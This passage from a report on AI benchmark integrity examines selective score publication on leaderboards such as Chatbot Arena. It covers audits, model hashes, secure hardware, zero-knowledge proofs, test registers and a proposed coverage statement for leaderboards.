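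All-or-nothing submission makes each entrant take every test and publish every score. Suppose a system would score 80, 75 and 40 on three tests. A developer that can choose would publish only the first two and average 77.5, but under this rule it has to publish all three and averages 65. However, developers of specialised systems and developers with little money may not enter, so the table could have complete results for fewer systems.

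### Which reforms Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms to Chatbot Arena in 2025. The right-hand column comes from Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawals | Applies to public models only; developers can withdraw unreleased ones and receive their results privately |
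| Announce a limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No number; developers may test several "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Remove equal shares of closed, open-weight and fully open models, such as the weakest 30% of each | No such rule |
| Show visitors the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
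| List all removed models | Adopted |

A limit of three variants would reduce score inflation substantially. With 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of three equally good variants scores about 5 points too high, compared with 13 for the highest-scoring of 27. But the suggested limit applies only to variants tested at the same time, so a developer could still test 27 in nine rounds of three. Singh and colleagues therefore want any limit to be combined with publishing all scores.

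Developers can have valid reasons to test unreleased models in private. Arena could allow this and still give readers most of what they need by publishing the number of variants a developer tried beside the score of the released model. It can count the variants because every private test takes place on its own site.

Arena has done more to ensure that the scored model is the one people can use. After the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, it promised in a statement quoted by Willison to update its policies. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must make it publicly available within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds that the public model differs from the scored one, it removes the score until it can test the public model. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference between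 two versions of a closed model.

The scored model can also have different instructions from the public one. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes a model's answers. Arena could therefore have scored a public model with instructions that the developer's customers don't get. The current version no longer mentions this option.

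### Random audits

An auditor can confirm a score by repeating the test. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* describes the process for MLPerf. The auditor connects to the company's system, checks that the hardware and software match the entry, and picks some tests to rerun, at random if desired. The new results should be within about 2% of the submitted ones.

The auditor can also check whether the system is replaying stored answers instead of running the model. To allow this, the company makes a small damaging change to the model and reruns the test. Speed should stay about the same, but accuracy should fall. If accuracy doesn't fall, the answers probably didn't come from the model.

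Organisers can deter false scores without auditing every company. Suppose a false score is worth $1 million to a company, and getting caught would instead cost it $10 million. If audits always detect false scores, cheating loses money on average once the chance of an audit exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The company must not be able to predict whether it will be audited. These audits check only the results a company submitted, so they don't reveal runs it kept private.

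### Fingerprints of models and tests

A closed developer that refuses to give an auditor its model can still publish a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the model's file. Outsiders can't work out the weights from the hash. Changing even one weight changes it, and in practice nobody can build a different model with the same hash.

Publishing a hash before a test is a form of cryptographic commitment, because it ties the developer to one model without revealing it. The procedure could run as follows:

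1. The developer publishes the hash of its model.
2. The organiser publishes the hash of the questions and the scoring program, but keeps the questions secret.
3. A public log stores both hashes with the date, in a form that nobody can alter later.
4. After the test, the organiser publishes the score beside the two hashes.
5. If a dispute arises, an auditor with access to the files recalculates the hashes.

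The organiser then can't quietly change the questions after seeing the answers, and the developer can't later claim that a different model earned the score. But the hashes alone don't prove the score is correct, since anyone can write any number beside them.

### Testing inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can link the score to the hashes. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

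1. The secure environment starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and test program. Neither can see the other's files.
4. The environment decrypts the files, calculates their hashes and runs the test.
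5. It publishes the overall score in a public log, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another secure environment, that environment checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer.

Most leaderboards lack the last step, which lets customers check that the model they are using is the one that was scored.

The prototype tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the protection. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The secure version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Using an ordinary processor raised the cost about 22-fold,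 and adding the protection slightly more than doubled it.

Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. A signed score for a compressed model can therefore be a poor guide to the full version that customers use.

Graphics chips with built-in protection have removed most of these problems. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, on four such chips. Protection reduced the model's output by about 1.5%, though poorly configured software can reduce it by 30 to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. Other measurements vary. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA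 H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of about 21% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 27–30% for one with 30 billion. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a performance loss of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion one. A developer could tolerate even a 40% loss on a test it runs once per release.

Asad and Grunseid also found that protection doesn't raise the chips' energy use. Secure hardware might therefore suit the AI Energy Score, whose organisers now rely on closed developers' assurances that their logs are unaltered. The signed statement would have to include the energy readings as well as the hashes.

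The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have found ways to attack such environments, and Asad and Grunseid measured only the protection's overhead, not whether it withstands attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust, but a thief could then steal the model by breaking the protection on any one maker's hardware.

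### Proving a score without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. Such a proof is a file that lets anyone confirm the result of a calculation without seeing the secret data that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied one type of proof to test scores:

1. A program translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions, and produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
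2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and saves the answers.
3. For each answer, the developer generates a proof that a model with the published hash produced it.
4. The developer publishes all the proofs together, or combines them into one proof of the overall score that keeps the individual answers private.
5. A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from a model with the same hash.

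Customers need to challenge only a sample of answers. If a developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, customers who challenge 60 answers at random have about a 95% chance of catching at least one from the cheaper model.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to make:

| Method | Model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 0.7 MB |
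| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds | 0.18 MB |
| Lightweight proof | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | A few milliseconds | 0.012 seconds | 3.4 MB |

The last two rows come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). With South and colleagues' method, proving a model's one-token answers to 500 test questions would take 16 days on one machine, and that model is far too small to be useful. With zkLLM, it would take a little over two days for a model 28,000 times as large, although the two methods may have run on different hardware. Developers can also shorten the process by making many proofs at once on separate machines.

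The lightweight method is fast because the developer commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation and then reveals only those along one path through the model. This gives less certainty than a proof of the whole calculation. It also reveals the weights on that path, which a developer that keeps its weights private may not accept.

Researchers are extending full proofs to larger models by dividing the work. In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can work in parallel. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, splits the calculation into small pieces and merges their proofs into one. This method can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A larger model has more pieces to prove, but its final proof is no larger and takes no longer to check.

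For now, secure hardware is more practical for large models. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to small models, or to occasional challenges to single answers.

### Five versions and one published score

Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, each with a true score of 70. On one test they happen to score 67, 68, 70, 71 and 74. The developer publishes the 74 with a zero-knowledge proof.

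The proof is valid because a model with the published hash did score 74. But the developer could have produced the same proof after testing only that version, so readers learn nothing about the other four. A signed score from secure hardware has the same limitation if the developer can choose which scores to release.

If a developer tests five versions of a model and publishes only the best score, a register would reveal the other four versions, provided the developer entered each one before testing it. Readers would see five entries but only one score. If the versions were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, readers could work out that the published score would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

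But if the questions are public, the developer can first test all five versions on its own computers. It can then register only the version that scored 74 and test it again. The register shows one entry and one result, so nothing appears to be missing.

The organiser can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and sending them only to secure hardware, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design. The hardware also has to log each run before it starts, or the developer could hide a bad result by switching the machine off before it logs the score. Inspecting developers' records at random is a weaker alternative. If each unregistered run has an independent 20% chance of discovery, all four would go undetected 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

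The developer could still compare the five versions on its own questions and enter only the one that scores highest. This wouldn't inflate the published score, because luck on the developer's questions doesn't carry over to the organiser's. The chosen version would score 70 on average on the organiser's test. Organisers can therefore allow private testing, as long as it doesn't use the questions that determine the published score.

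### A shared format for results

Gaps are hard to find when results are scattered across papers, websites and company reports. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of the same name that puts these results into one format. Each record covers one run and has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether a high score is good or bad. Contributors can't edit an accepted record. They have to add a correction or retract it openly, so old results don't silently disappear.

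The collection keeps conflicting results side by side, so readers can see disagreements that a table with only one score per model on each test would hide. Llama 65B, for example, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers used different software.

By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. There are about 50.5 million possible pairings of a model with a benchmark, and at most around 0.4% of them have a result. Many details are also missing. Across the 31 source formats, an average of 23% of results included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

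Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the collection depends on what people contribute. Its format marks missing settings, but a test that nobody reported leaves no record. The project would need to combine its records with eligibility lists and test registers to show such gaps.

### A coverage statement

Organisers could put the most important facts about missing results into a short statement beside each leaderboard. The example below is invented and reuses the earlier case of 20 systems, of which 14 were tested and 12 passed.

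| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligible systems | All 20 chat models on public sale on 1 December 2026; full list attached |
| Systems with a result | 14 of 20, which account for about 85% of use |
| Reasons for the gaps | 3 developers declined; the organiser lacked the money to test 2 systems; 1 came out too late |
| Test | One set of secret questions, with its hash logged on 1 November |
| Runs started | 21: 14 with published scores, 3 technical failures and 4 unpublished variants of system K |
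| Who ran the tests | The organiser for 9 systems, the developers for 5 |
| Is the scored model the one in use? | Tested through the public service for 9; hash checked for 3; developer's written promise for 2 |
| Result | 12 of 14 passed; the pass rate for all 20 is between 60% and 90% |

The statement should name any system with unpublished variants, because those variants affect that system's score most. If system K passed but its developer chose the best of five versions, a cautious reader might treat the pass as unknown. The possible pass rate for all 20 systems would then range from 55% to 90%.

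Most organisers already know nearly everything in this statement, so writing it would take little work. The hardest entry is the number of runs, which they can be sure of only if every run takes place on their own site or on hardware that logs it. Otherwise they should write "unknown", because readers could take a blank to mean that there were no other runs.
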